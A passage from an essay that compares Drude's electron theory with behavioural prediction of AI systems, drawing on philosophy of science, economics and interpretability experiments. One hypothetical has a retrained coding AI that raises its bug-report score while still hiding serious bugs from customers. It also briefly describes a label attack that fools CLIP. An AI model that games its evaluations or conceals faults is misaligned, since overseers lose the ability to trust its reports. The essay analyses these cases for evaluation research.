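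Predicting τ for a particular metal took much longer. In the 1930s Eduard Grüneisen extended Bloch's work into a formula with two constants that physicists fit to each metal. The formula assumes vibrations and electron energies very unlike those in most metals. In 1978 Allen and Butler reported a calculation for palladium that used realistic vibrations and electron energies and had no adjustable constants. It gave the right size for the resistivity and roughly the right temperature dependence, but fitted the measurements slightly less well than Grüneisen's formula. They still considered it an advance because, without adjustable constants, the remaining disagreement can show where the theory is incomplete.

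Physicists still argue about what happens in a collision. In the standard account, an electron in a perfect but vibrating crystal changes direction only by creating or absorbing a phonon, the smallest unit of lattice vibration, so every collision also exchanges energy. Heller, Graf and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Elastic and Quasielastic Electron Scattering in Perfect Crystals*. They argue that the usual calculation leaves out the recoil of the crystal as a whole, and that when it is included, electrons can change direction while exchanging little or no energy. They cite experiments in which electrons lose their direction much faster than they lose their energy. If they are right, textbooks have misdescribed the basic event behind electrical resistance for nearly a century, but σ = ne²τ/m remains as accurate as before.

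### Which assumption was at fault

Sommerfeld corrected the heat capacity and the Lorenz number without knowing what electrons scatter from. According to *Transport*, he kept Drude's free electrons and τ, but replaced the classical statistics (the rule for how energy is shared among the electrons) with statistics that obey Pauli's exclusion principle. Bloch later explained the scattering, and his explanation changed neither result.

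The new statistics corrected other predictions too. After 1925 physicists knew that each electron is a tiny magnet. In a classical gas with copper's electron density, these magnets should align with a field strongly enough to give a susceptibility of 2.2 × 10⁻³ at 300 K, and a higher one at lower temperatures. *Historical introduction* (1984), a chapter in a Cambridge monograph, credits Pauli with resolving the discrepancy in 1927. Most of the electrons cannot flip to align with the field, because another electron already occupies the state they would flip into. This lowers the predicted susceptibility to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly independent of temperature and roughly in line with experiment.

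For thermopower, putting Sommerfeld's heat capacity into Q = −c/(3ne) gives −0.5 microvolts per kelvin for copper. That is far better than −43, but it is still too small by a factor of three or four and has the wrong sign. *Transport* traces the sign to how the lattice shapes the electrons' energies. The full formula also depends on how τ changes with an electron's energy, which measuring resistance doesn't reveal. So scattering does matter here, but only once the much larger error in the statistics is corrected.

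| What Drude's model got wrong | Does τ matter? | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity | No | New statistics (Sommerfeld, 1928) |
| Lorenz number, by a factor of about two | Not if heat and charge share the same τ | New statistics (Sommerfeld, 1928) |
| Size of the thermopower | Hardly | New statistics (Sommerfeld, 1928) |
| Sign of the thermopower in copper | Yes, through its change with energy | Energy bands and scattering (1930s) |
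| Sign of the Hall coefficient | No | Energy bands (Peierls, 1929) |
| Magnetoresistance | Only once other assumptions change | Energy bands (about 1930) |
| Diamagnetism of free electrons | No | Quantum theory of their orbits (Landau, 1930) |
| Rise of resistivity with temperature | Yes | Scattering by vibrations (Bloch, 1928) |

Everyone could see that Drude's model did not explain the collisions. This gap thus caused one clear failure, which was that the model got the rise of resistivity with temperature wrong. It got the heat capacity and the Lorenz number wrong because of an assumption that most physicists regarded as established and that had worked well for simple gases.

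The new statistics could not explain positive Hall coefficients, because −1/ne does not depend on the statistics either. The explanation required the energy bands that follow from Bloch's theory. In a crystal, the electrons' allowed energies form bands separated by gaps. Near the top of a band, the lattice reflects an electron's wave so strongly that a push in one direction accelerates the electron in the opposite direction. If a band is full except for a few states near the top, its electrons together carry current as though the band contained only a few positive particles, called holes, one for each empty state. Rudolf Peierls used this behaviour in 1929 to explain the positive Hall coefficients. Drude's positive carriers had been right in a sense, although no positive particle moves through the metal. The bands also explain insulators, in which every occupied band is full and the electrons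 cannot respond to a field.

### Why independent electrons worked

Bloch had explained how electrons get past the ions but not how they get past each other, and Allen and Butler note that this objection to Drude's gas remained. Drude, Sommerfeld and Bloch all treated each electron as if it moved independently, although electrons in a metal repel each other with energies comparable to their kinetic energies.

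Electrons rarely collide with each other partly because of the exclusion principle. Two electrons can collide only if both end up in empty states, and in a cold electron gas the empty states within reach lie in a thin layer near the Fermi energy. An electron in that layer can collide only with another electron in the layer, and the energy they share must leave both in empty states. Each condition multiplies the chance of a collision by about k_BT/ε_F. *The Drude Model* gives the combined reduction as the square of this ratio, which for copper at 300 K is about one in 73,000.

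That makes collisions rare, but the repulsion is still there. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau showed why it has so little effect, in what is now called Fermi liquid theory. He argued that if the repulsion in a gas of non-interacting electrons is slowly turned up, and nothing abrupt happens on the way, each state of the gas changes smoothly into a state of the real metal. With the repulsion present, a moving electron pushes its neighbours aside and drags a disturbance along with it. The electron together with its disturbance, called a quasiparticle, has the same charge as the original electron and obeys the same exclusion principle, but has a different effective mass.

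Physicists can therefore keep Sommerfeld's formulas and adjust the electron's mass. The electrons' heat capacity is 1.38 times the free-electron value in copper and 1.26 times in sodium, as if the electrons were that much heavier. The lattice and its vibrations also contribute to this increase. The mass cancels from the Lorenz number, so the Wiedemann-Franz law still holds despite the repulsion between electrons. Drude's assumption in 1900 that this repulsion could be ignored looked absurd but was a good one, for a reason that depends on quantum mechanics and that he could not have given.

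### Where the repaired theory fails

Landau's argument fails when something abrupt does happen. In a superconductor, for example, electrons form pairs, and the metal no longer resembles the gas it started from. Bloch's account of scattering also has a limit, which Allen and Butler put at a free path of roughly 1 to 2 nanometres. In compounds such as Nb₃Sn, which scatter electrons very strongly, the resistivity rises with temperature and then flattens out, whereas the simple theory predicts a steady rise.

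The Wiedemann-Franz law fails whenever collisions affect heat and charge differently, as they do even in pure copper at around 20 to 30 K. The vibrations that remain at such temperatures carry little momentum, so they barely deflect an electron, but they can still take away its extra energy. They therefore impede heat more than current, and L can fall below half its usual value.

A much larger violation occurs in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2025 physicists at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru reported that in very clean graphene at low temperature, the ratio was more than 200 times the standard value. The effect appears when the sheet contains nearly equal numbers of electrons and holes, which collide with each other so often that they flow like a fluid. An electric field drives electrons and holes in opposite directions, so their collisions hold back the current.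 A temperature difference drives them in the same direction, so their collisions do little to hold back the heat. Heat and charge therefore have different values of τ, and τ no longer cancels out of the ratio.

Lorentz's warning of 1905 concerned the opposite case, in which collisions between electrons hold back the heat but not the current.

### What physicists could have foreseen in 1900

Most of the evidence against Drude's model was older than the model. Dulong and Petit's law dated from 1819, Lenz's resistance measurements from 1838 and Thomson's work on magnetoresistance from the 1850s. Hall coefficients of both signs were known by the 1880s. These failures concerned ordinary metals at ordinary temperatures, so a physicist could have found them without extrapolating, by working out what else a gas of free electrons implies and checking it against existing measurements. Reinganum did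 this for the heat capacity within months.

Bohr's proof about diamagnetism was a new argument, but it used only classical mechanics and statistics, so somebody could have produced it a decade earlier. But nobody could have raised the magnetism of electron spins as a problem before spin was proposed in 1925, or observed the violation of the Wiedemann-Franz law in graphene before graphene was isolated.

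It was much harder to foresee which of Drude's successes would last. The predicted Lorenz number moved closer to the measurements when Sommerfeld removed equipartition from the model. Before then, the natural inference was that the prediction would fail, because Reinganum had shown that Drude's successes depended on equipartition, and the heat capacities suggested that equipartition was wrong for electrons.

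## The view that tested predictions deserve trust without a mechanism

In 1901, a physicist could have set aside the doubts about equipartition and kept Drude's explanation of the Wiedemann-Franz law because the predicted ratio matched the measurements. That decision would have turned out to be right. People who hold the first of the three views think such decisions are usually sound. They trust a prediction because similar predictions have passed varied tests, and they don't trust it less because the mechanism is unknown.

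### Van Fraassen's empirical adequacy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out a careful version of this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Such a theory may also describe things he considered unobservable, such as electrons, and those descriptions may be false. Van Fraassen held that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and that scientists can accept a theory without believing anything more about it.

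Van Fraassen argues partly from caution. A true theory is always empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory may be false, so believing that a theory is true carries a greater risk of error than believing only that it is empirically adequate. No observation could show that the extra belief was correct. The usual objection is that the success of a false theory would be a miracle. Van Fraassen replied that theories go through something like natural selection. Scientists discard the ones that predict badly, so the ones still in use predict well, whether or not they are true. Physicists treated the parts of Drude's model in much this way, keeping the conductivity formula and discarding the classical heat capacity.

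Empirical adequacy is a demanding standard, though, because it covers every observable event, including those nobody has measured yet. Drude's model as a whole never met it. No finite set of tests can establish that a theory meets it, so van Fraassen's account explains what someone who trusts a theory has to believe, but not how many tests justify that belief.

The argument also applies only partly to AI systems. Van Fraassen was concerned with things that nobody can observe, whereas engineers can record every number inside a neural network but don't understand what the numbers do. His argument supports relying on a behavioural model without believing any account of the network's internals, but it gives no reason to leave those internals unexamined.

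### Friedman's argument about assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman made a more practical case in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Critics had objected that real firms do not calculate their profits the way economic theory assumes. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. An expert billiard player, for instance, makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, so those equations predict his shots well although he has never seen them.

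Friedman also discussed the formula for falling bodies, s = ½gt², which assumes a vacuum. It works well for a solid ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The assumption is false in both cases, so knowing that it is false isn't enough to identify which prediction will fail. People learned where the formula works by trying it, and Friedman considered a description of when it works to be an essential part of the theory.

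Friedman still saw a use for mechanisms, because they connect a prediction to more evidence. One can predict where the leaves on a tree will be densest by supposing that each leaf seeks out sunlight. Friedman preferred the explanation that sunlight helps leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena.

By Friedman's standard, whether Drude's model succeeds depends on what it is meant to explain. It does well as a theory of currents in wires but badly as a theory of everything electrons do in a metal. Its users therefore have to choose which phenomena it should explain before they see the results, because someone who narrows the range after every failure can keep any theory.

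### The response to alternating fields

The Wiedemann-Franz law is awkward evidence for this view, because Drude's good number came partly from errors that cancelled. The response of metals to alternating fields is better evidence. The formula for it follows from the drag equation, dp/dt = −p/τ + F, with F = −eE. If the field oscillates as e^(−iωt), so does the average momentum, and dp/dt becomes −iωp. Solving for p gives

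p = −eτE/(1 − iωτ)

The current density is −nep/m, so the conductivity is

σ(ω) = σ₀/(1 − iωτ), with σ₀ = ne²τ/m

The complex number is a compact way of describing two currents at once. Its real and imaginary parts are

σ₁ = σ₀/(1 + ω²τ²) and σ₂ = σ₀ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²)

The first part, σ₁, describes current that rises and falls in step with the field and heats the metal. The second part, σ₂, describes current that lags a quarter of a cycle behind and causes no net heating. In a slowly changing field, an electron collides many times during each cycle, so the current keeps up with the field and σ₁ is close to σ₀. In a rapidly changing field, the field reverses before most electrons have collided. The electrons swing back and forth, limited mainly by their inertia, and σ₂ dominates. The two parts are equal when ωτ = 1, where σ₁ has fallen to half of σ₀ and σ₂ reaches its peak.

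A measurement with a steady current fixes σ₀, and a single value of τ must then fit both curves at every frequency. The test also determines τ separately from the number of electrons, which measuring resistance alone cannot do, as Einstein complained in 1911.

### Tests in heavy-fermion metals

For copper at room temperature, Drude's model predicts that the real and imaginary parts of the conductivity become equal at about 6 terahertz, in the infrared. Most ordinary metals are similar, and at infrared frequencies and above, other processes also absorb light and obscure the conductivity curve. Physicists could measure the curve much more clearly in heavy-fermion metals, compounds in which interactions make the electrons behave, at low temperatures, as if they were up to a thousand times heavier. These electrons move slowly and so take longer to reach their next collision, which shifts the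 curve down to microwave frequencies.

Marc Scheffler and his co-workers first reported the full curve in 2005 for a compound of uranium, palladium and aluminium whose electrons act as if they were 66 times as heavy as free electrons. *Microwave conductivity of heavy fermions in UPd2Al3* (Scheffler, Dressel and Jourdan, 2010) describes the experiment. The team pressed a 150-nanometre film of the compound against the open end of a coaxial cable and measured how it reflected microwaves between 45 megahertz and 40 gigahertz. At 2.75 K, a τ of 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, about 1,900 times the value for copper at room temperature, fitted both σ₁ and σ₂ over the whole range. This τ puts the crossover at 3.3 gigahertz, so the measurements ran from about one seventieth of the crossover frequency to twelve times it.

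Drude's formula also implies that resistivity is proportional to 1/τ if the number of electrons and their effective mass stay constant. Between 2 and 6 K, the resistivity and the value of 1/τ taken from the shape of the curves changed in the same proportion. Two less perfect films, with higher resistance, had shorter relaxation times and a crossover at higher frequencies, as the formula predicts.

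This success is surprising, because the electrons in such a compound interact strongly and Drude assumed that they do not interact. Scheffler and colleagues explain that the shape of the curve requires only that a current decays exponentially once nothing drives it. That can be true of both classical and quantum-mechanical electrons, so the formula still works even though physicists have abandoned Drude's classical picture.

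The evidence is narrow, however. Scheffler, Schlegel and colleagues (2013), in *Microwave spectroscopy on heavy-fermion systems*, count only two heavy-fermion compounds studied over a broad band of microwave frequencies, both of which showed the predicted response. The fitted τ also does not match every other measurement. Experiments on how the compound's magnetism oscillates in a strong field gave relaxation times 4 to 11 times shorter. Such gaps are common, partly because these experiments register small deflections that barely slow a current.

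### Tests in ordinary metals

Whether ordinary metals follow the formula depends on the metal, on the frequency and on how much one asks of the fit. In 1985 Ordal, Bell and colleagues, in *Optical properties of fourteen metals in the infrared and far infrared*, fitted it to infrared data and calculated what resistivity each fit implied for a steady current. They then compared the results with handbook values. These are six of the metals, in millionths of an ohm-centimetre:

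| Metal | Resistivity implied by the infrared fit | Measured with a steady current |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Aluminium | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Gold | 2.43 | 2.20 |
| Copper | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| Cobalt | 17.3 | 5.80 |
| Palladium | 3.84 | 10.55 |

The agreement for silver and aluminium is striking because infrared light oscillates trillions of times a second, whereas a steady current does not oscillate. For cobalt and palladium, the fit is off by a factor of about three. Ordal and his co-workers had not expected the formula to suit these transition metals in the near infrared, where the metals' energy bands complicate their response to light. They also fitted the curves by eye, so small differences in the table mean little.

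Olmon, Slovick and colleagues (2012), in *Optical dielectric function of gold*, made a more precise test on three kinds of gold surface, including a single crystal. They used light from the infrared to the ultraviolet, with photon energies of 0.05 to 4.14 electronvolts. Drude's formula described gold well up to about 1.8 electronvolts, at the red end of the visible range. Above that, light starts to lift electrons from a lower energy band into the one that carries current. Drude's model has no bands, so it leaves out this extra absorption, which gives gold its colour.

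Olmon and colleagues' best value for τ was 14 ± 3 femtoseconds, but gold's resistance to a steady current implies 30. Well above the crossover, the predicted absorption is proportional to 1/τ, so a physicist who took τ from the resistance would predict less than half the measured absorption. Earlier optical experiments on gold gave values from 9 to 25 femtoseconds. Olmon and colleagues suspect that systematic errors caused much of that spread, since their own three samples differed far less than the published results.

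At lower frequencies, *Terahertz spectroscopy for all-optical spintronic characterization of the spin-Hall-effect metals Pt, W* (2018) reports good fits for thin metal films between 0.5 and 5.5 terahertz, with both σ₀ and τ adjusted to the data. For gold, then, the Drude formula gives the shape of the curve reliably through the infrared, but the value of τ is uncertain by a factor of two, and the formula fails at visible frequencies above red. For transition metals such as cobalt, the formula is only roughly accurate even in the infrared.

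### The top-down case for AI systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a related argument about AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal computations, has produced little for the effort spent on it, and they expect this to continue because of the nature of neural networks.

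Hendrycks and Hiscott regard a large network as a complex system, with a huge number of parts and countless weak connections between them. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules of air, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing entire layers from a network often has little effect on its behaviour, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

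They also argue that a short explanation of a leading AI system must omit most of the detail, including the unusual cases in which the system is most likely to do harm. The system's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the system does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller system to do the same thing.

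The argument about size is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever fully explain a large network in a few sentences, but it counts just as much against behavioural models. A trend line or a description such as "it acts like a helpful assistant" is shorter still, and it also omits the unusual cases. A partial explanation can be useful without covering everything a system does. Bloch's theory of scattering was useful long before anyone could calculate τ for a particular metal.

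The comparison with meteorology also gives purely behavioural prediction less support than it seems to. Weather models ignore molecules, but they describe a mechanism at a coarser scale, with equations for how air moves and carries heat. Those equations imply what would change if the sea were warmer. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a similar approach for AI called representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity spread across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change what the system does. They argue against explaining behaviour neuron by neuron, but their method still involves looking inside the network, so they do not propose to rely on outputs alone.

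### Learning to forecast behaviour

The experiment by Levy and colleagues comes closer to testing the view itself. They trained their forecasting networks on two tasks, one of which was to predict how often an answer would recur. If seven of ten runs gave the same answer, the correct forecast for each of those seven was 6/9, because six of the other nine runs agreed with it.

The other task was to estimate how much the answer depended on each piece of the question. To get the correct values, the researchers deleted one piece at a time and ran the system ten more times. If an answer appeared in 90% of the original runs and 30% of the runs without some piece, that piece scored (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. In both tasks the forecaster saw only the question and the system's written reasoning and answer from a single run.

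The questions came from three collections: mathematical word problems, factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, and logic puzzles. The main system under study was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have published its training data, and the second was the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers tested on the last two collections only. Besides comparing the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers tried a simple internal signal for each task, such as the probability that the system assigned to its own final answer. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means that a method put every case in the right order and 0 means that its order was no better than chance:

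| Method | Repeating the answer | Dependence on each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Simple internal signal | 0.206 | 0.016 |

The written reasoning helped much more with predicting repeated answers than with predicting dependence on each piece. Without it, the score of the forecaster for OLMo fell from 0.568 to 0.316 on the first task, but only from 0.723 to 0.714 on the second.

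This is good evidence that accurate forecasts of some behaviour do not require an explanation a person can understand. The two strong AI systems could read the reasoning as an explanation, but that helped them very little on repeated answers. But the advantage over them was not always large. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the system a hint at the answer and asked how likely it was to have answered differently without the hint. A forecaster adapted to this task scored 0.800, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768.

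### Where the regime ends

The main objection to this view is that a good record of predictions does not show where the predictions will start to fail. In the microwave experiment, the formula fitted the uranium compound up to 40 gigahertz, and nothing in the fitted curve indicated that a limit was close. Yet other experiments had found absorption at frequencies as low as 60 gigahertz that the formula does not describe.

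The forecasters also did worse on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on. The OLMo forecaster scored 0.568 at predicting repeated answers on new questions from the three collections used to train it. Another, trained on factual claims with the numerical ones left out, scored 0.311 on the numerical claims. Forecasters trained on two collections and tested on the third scored 0.242 on factual claims, 0.118 on word problems and 0.005 on logic puzzles. Further training on the logic puzzles raised that score to 0.438, but someone first had to notice the problem. The forecaster gives a number between 0 and 1 for every question, whether or not it has learned anything relevant.

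Defenders can reply, much as Friedman did, that a prediction should come with a statement of where it has worked. They would test widely, rely on predictions only under the conditions tested, and watch for gradual changes in the system or in what people ask of it.

Wide testing requires varied tests as well as many of them. For their main comparison, the researchers set aside a random sample of questions, which checks a forecaster only on material like its training data. Setting aside a whole collection of questions gave a much better warning of what would happen elsewhere. Running many tests does help with rare failures. If a tester sees no harmful answer in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests, and it applies only if the requests resemble the tested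 ones.

Watching for drift is practical when errors are frequent and do little harm. An operator could rerun a small sample of each week's questions ten times and compare the results with the forecasts, which would soon show if the forecaster had stopped working. But this finds a failure only after it has happened, which may be acceptable when accuracy declines slowly but is little help if the first failure deletes a company's records.

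Keeping within the tested conditions is the hardest part of the reply to carry out. For the uranium compound at a given temperature, the only condition that matters is the frequency, so a physicist can mark the tested range on an axis. Requests to an AI system differ in wording, subject, length, purpose and much else, and almost every one is new in some respect. To stay within the tested range, an operator has to decide which of those differences matter, and a list of passed tests is not enough to decide that.

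## The view that trust beyond the tested range needs a mechanism

Knowing how a system works is one way to decide which differences matter. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, an AI system that learned from the internet to match images with text. When somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this, and a tester with thousands of photographs of unlabelled fruit would have had little reason to suspect that a label mattered. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found artificial neurons that respond both to images and to written words, and anyone who knows about these neurons can predict what a label might do.

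People who think trust requires a mechanism can accept that a good record justifies relying on a prediction under conditions already tested. They argue that under new conditions one also has to know what produced the record, because otherwise one can't tell whether the same cause is still operating.

### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory's predictive success is evidence that it has the mechanism right. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that it is. If electrons exist and behave roughly as physicists describe, we should expect laboratory instruments to respond as they do, but if electrons don't exist, the match between the theory and the instrument readings is what Smart called a "cosmic coincidence". Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true, is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the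 success of science a miracle".

If they are right, there is a reason to trust a successful theory on new cases. A roughly true description of electrons should also hold in an untested metal, because the electrons there are the same. Van Fraassen's comparison with natural selection offers no such reason. Pizzochero quotes the philosopher Jarrett Leplin's objection that selection explains how scientists came to have successful theories but not why any particular one succeeds. A theory that had passed its tests by luck would also have survived the selection, and it could fail the next test.

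Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) challenges Smart and Putnam with a list of theories that were successful in their day although the things they described do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Physicists treated heat as a fluid called caloric, and light as a wave in a medium called the ether. Sadi Carnot found the upper limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824 while thinking of heat as caloric, and engineers still use the result. Laudan also pointed to the opposite case, the atomic theory of the eighteenth century, which described real things but had little success. He argued that if so many successful theories turned out to be false, the success of today's theories is weak evidence that they are true.

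Realists reply that many theories on the list come from young sciences that had made few precise predictions. Drude's model is harder to dismiss this way, because it rested on an established theory of gases and gave a definite value for the Lorenz number.

### Success from offsetting errors

Pizzochero uses the two offsetting errors behind Drude's Lorenz number to argue that the kind of coincidence Smart found incredible does sometimes happen.

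He also objects to equating coincidences with miracles. Calling a success a miracle means giving up on explaining it, but coincidences have explanations. Van Fraassen observed that two friends may meet at the market by chance, although each had a reason for going there. In Drude's case, physicists can say exactly what the two errors were and why they offset each other. Pizzochero concludes that luck of this kind is a legitimate explanation of a theory's success, and that philosophers on both sides had neglected it.

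He gives two more examples of how adding truth to a false theory can make its predictions worse. In 1916 Sommerfeld derived a formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines by assuming that electrons move in elliptical orbits. These orbits do not exist, but Paul Dirac's quantum theory of 1928 gives the same formula. The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave nature and its spin, and that these omissions happen to cancel in hydrogen, so correcting only one would have made the formula less accurate. The philosopher Peter Vickers disputes that this was luck, because the two theories share some mathematical structure. The second example is a common approximation that physicists now use to calculate the energy of a metal's surface. It makes one part of the energy too large and another too small, and the total is close to correct. A more refined approximation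 improves both parts but gives a worse total.

These cases weaken the inference from a model's predictive success to the truth of its mechanism. A physicist who trusted Drude's speed for electrons in copper because his model predicted the Lorenz number well would have been wrong by a factor of 13. But the cases also give a reason to be careful with extrapolation, because errors that cancel in one quantity may not cancel in another. Nobody could have told from the good agreement for the Lorenz number that the model would fail for the thermopower.

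A realist can answer that the no-miracles argument is about science in general, so one lucky theory does not refute it. If a student gets a high mark by cheating, teachers can still believe that high marks usually come from understanding. Pizzochero finds this reply too easy. The more precise a success is, the more strongly realists want to infer truth from it, so they cannot dismiss a precise success that rests on false assumptions. He adds that realists answered Laudan by examining individual theories to find which parts had produced their success. The claim that most successful theories are roughly true is too general to be informative about any one of them.

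That last point matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular behavioural model. Even if nine in ten successful theories were roughly true, they would want to know whether this one was the exception. A teacher who suspects cheating can ask the student to explain the answer, or can set a different question. Asking for an explanation is like looking for a mechanism, and setting a different question is like testing more widely, so the comparison does not show that a mechanism is necessary.

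### The Lucas critique

Economists have a further reason to distrust fitted relations, since people may change their behaviour when somebody acts on the prediction. In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that for almost a century British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others found a similar relation between unemployment and inflation, and some took it to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas criticised this use of fitted relations in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976).

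A simple version of the argument supposes that unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation πᵉ that people expect:

u = u₀ − a(π − πᵉ)

Firms that can sell at unexpectedly high prices infer that demand for their own products has risen, and hire more workers. As long as inflation varies unpredictably around zero, expected inflation πᵉ is 0 and the data fall along the line u = u₀ − aπ. If u₀ is 5% and a is 0.5, the line predicts that steady inflation of 4% would reduce unemployment to 3%. But if the government adopts that policy, people come to expect the inflation, πᵉ rises to 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

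The line relating inflation to unemployment summarised the data accurately for as long as the old policy lasted. Lucas accepted that such relations could forecast well in the short run, but he denied that they could show what would happen under a new policy, because the policy changes the relation itself. He proposed deriving people's behaviour from what they want and are able to do, which a new policy should leave largely unchanged. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%, a combination that was not on the line, though a sharp rise in the price of oil was also partly responsible.

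An AI system can change because its developers retrain it, sometimes on the same scores they use to predict its behaviour. Drude's model did not have this problem, because fitting τ to copper's resistance does not change the electrons.

Suppose a company compares a dozen versions of an AI system that writes software. The versions that report more of their own bugs on a standard test also hide fewer bugs from customers, so the test score is a useful behavioural model. The company then retrains the system on the test, rewarding it for each bug it reports, and the score rises from 60% to 95%. If the old relation still holds, the new version will rarely hide a bug from a customer. It may hold, if the training has made the system more forthcoming in general. But the system may now report bugs only when a task resembles the test, or it may report many trivial bugs and still leave out the serious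 ones. The company can't tell which has happened from the earlier data, because none of the earlier versions had been trained to raise the score.

The retraining corresponds to the new policy, and the relation between score and behaviour corresponds to Phillips's curve. In Lucas's argument the relation breaks because people's expectations change, whereas retraining changes the network directly. Keeping the test out of the training data helps, but a developer who builds fifty versions and releases the one with the best score has still optimised for the test. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Peter Chang as saying that once engineers have a metric they are "really, really good at optimizing" it. He hoped this would lead to better AI systems, but optimising a score can also make it stop being a good predictor.

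If the company knew how the network came to report a bug, it could check whether the process depended on features found only in the test. Lucas wanted the same kind of knowledge in economics. But his remedy needs a correct account of how people form expectations, and an economist who gets that wrong can be misled as badly as one who relies on a fitted line.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

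Chang's remark was about an experiment that tested whether a neural network can predict extremely well without having learned the mechanism. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose the orbits of planets because the history is well known. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

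F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and cannonballs, about which Kepler's ellipses give no information.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

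Next they tested whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. If it had, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to calculate forces, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. They trained it further on 1% of the force values for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and then ran a symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Newton's law never came out. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which was

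F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a much simpler method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law all five times.

The strange formulas describe the transformer's outputs and were not found inside the network. A search of this kind always returns a formula, so these are probably just the best available fits to outputs that follow no simple law. In a smaller trial, Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose AI systems of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's whole path and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the systems' guesses for the remaining values were poor too, though much stronger systems have appeared since.

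In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network therefore had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without a good map of positions, a network cannot work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

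Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, used simpler orbits around a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then checked which quantities they could calculate from its internal activity with a linear formula. They could recover the gravitational force almost perfectly when the network could use only two positions, but less accurately when it could use a hundred. With a hundred, they could recover the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

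The network with Kepler's geometry, which used a hundred positions, made better predictions than the one with Newton's forces. A fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. The case for mechanisms requires the network with Newton's forces to do better in conditions very different from its training. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would, but they did not test this.

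Both experiments concern predictors of planetary motion. In the analogy with behavioural models, the AI system takes the place of the planets and the behavioural model takes the place of the transformer. The lesson for behavioural models is that near-perfect predictions of one quantity do not guarantee good predictions of a closely related one. Vafa and colleagues changed the quantity from positions to forces but kept to orbits of the same general kind. The failure is therefore more like that of Drude's model on heat capacity than like a car's on ice, and it does not show that the transformer would have mispredicted unfamiliar orbits. The motion of planets also follows from a short law, while nobody knows whether the behaviour of a large AI system follows from anything so simple.

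The transformer example applies more directly to behavioural models of AI systems, because the transformer is itself an AI system. Anyone who expected it to learn forces easily, based on its scores on orbits, would have been using a behavioural model of it and would have been wrong.

### Whether new regimes require knowledge of internals

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that accurate prediction in new situations or regimes is "difficult (arguably impossible)" without understanding the system's internals. Their reason is that a finite set of tests cannot capture everything a system might do, and some behaviour appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

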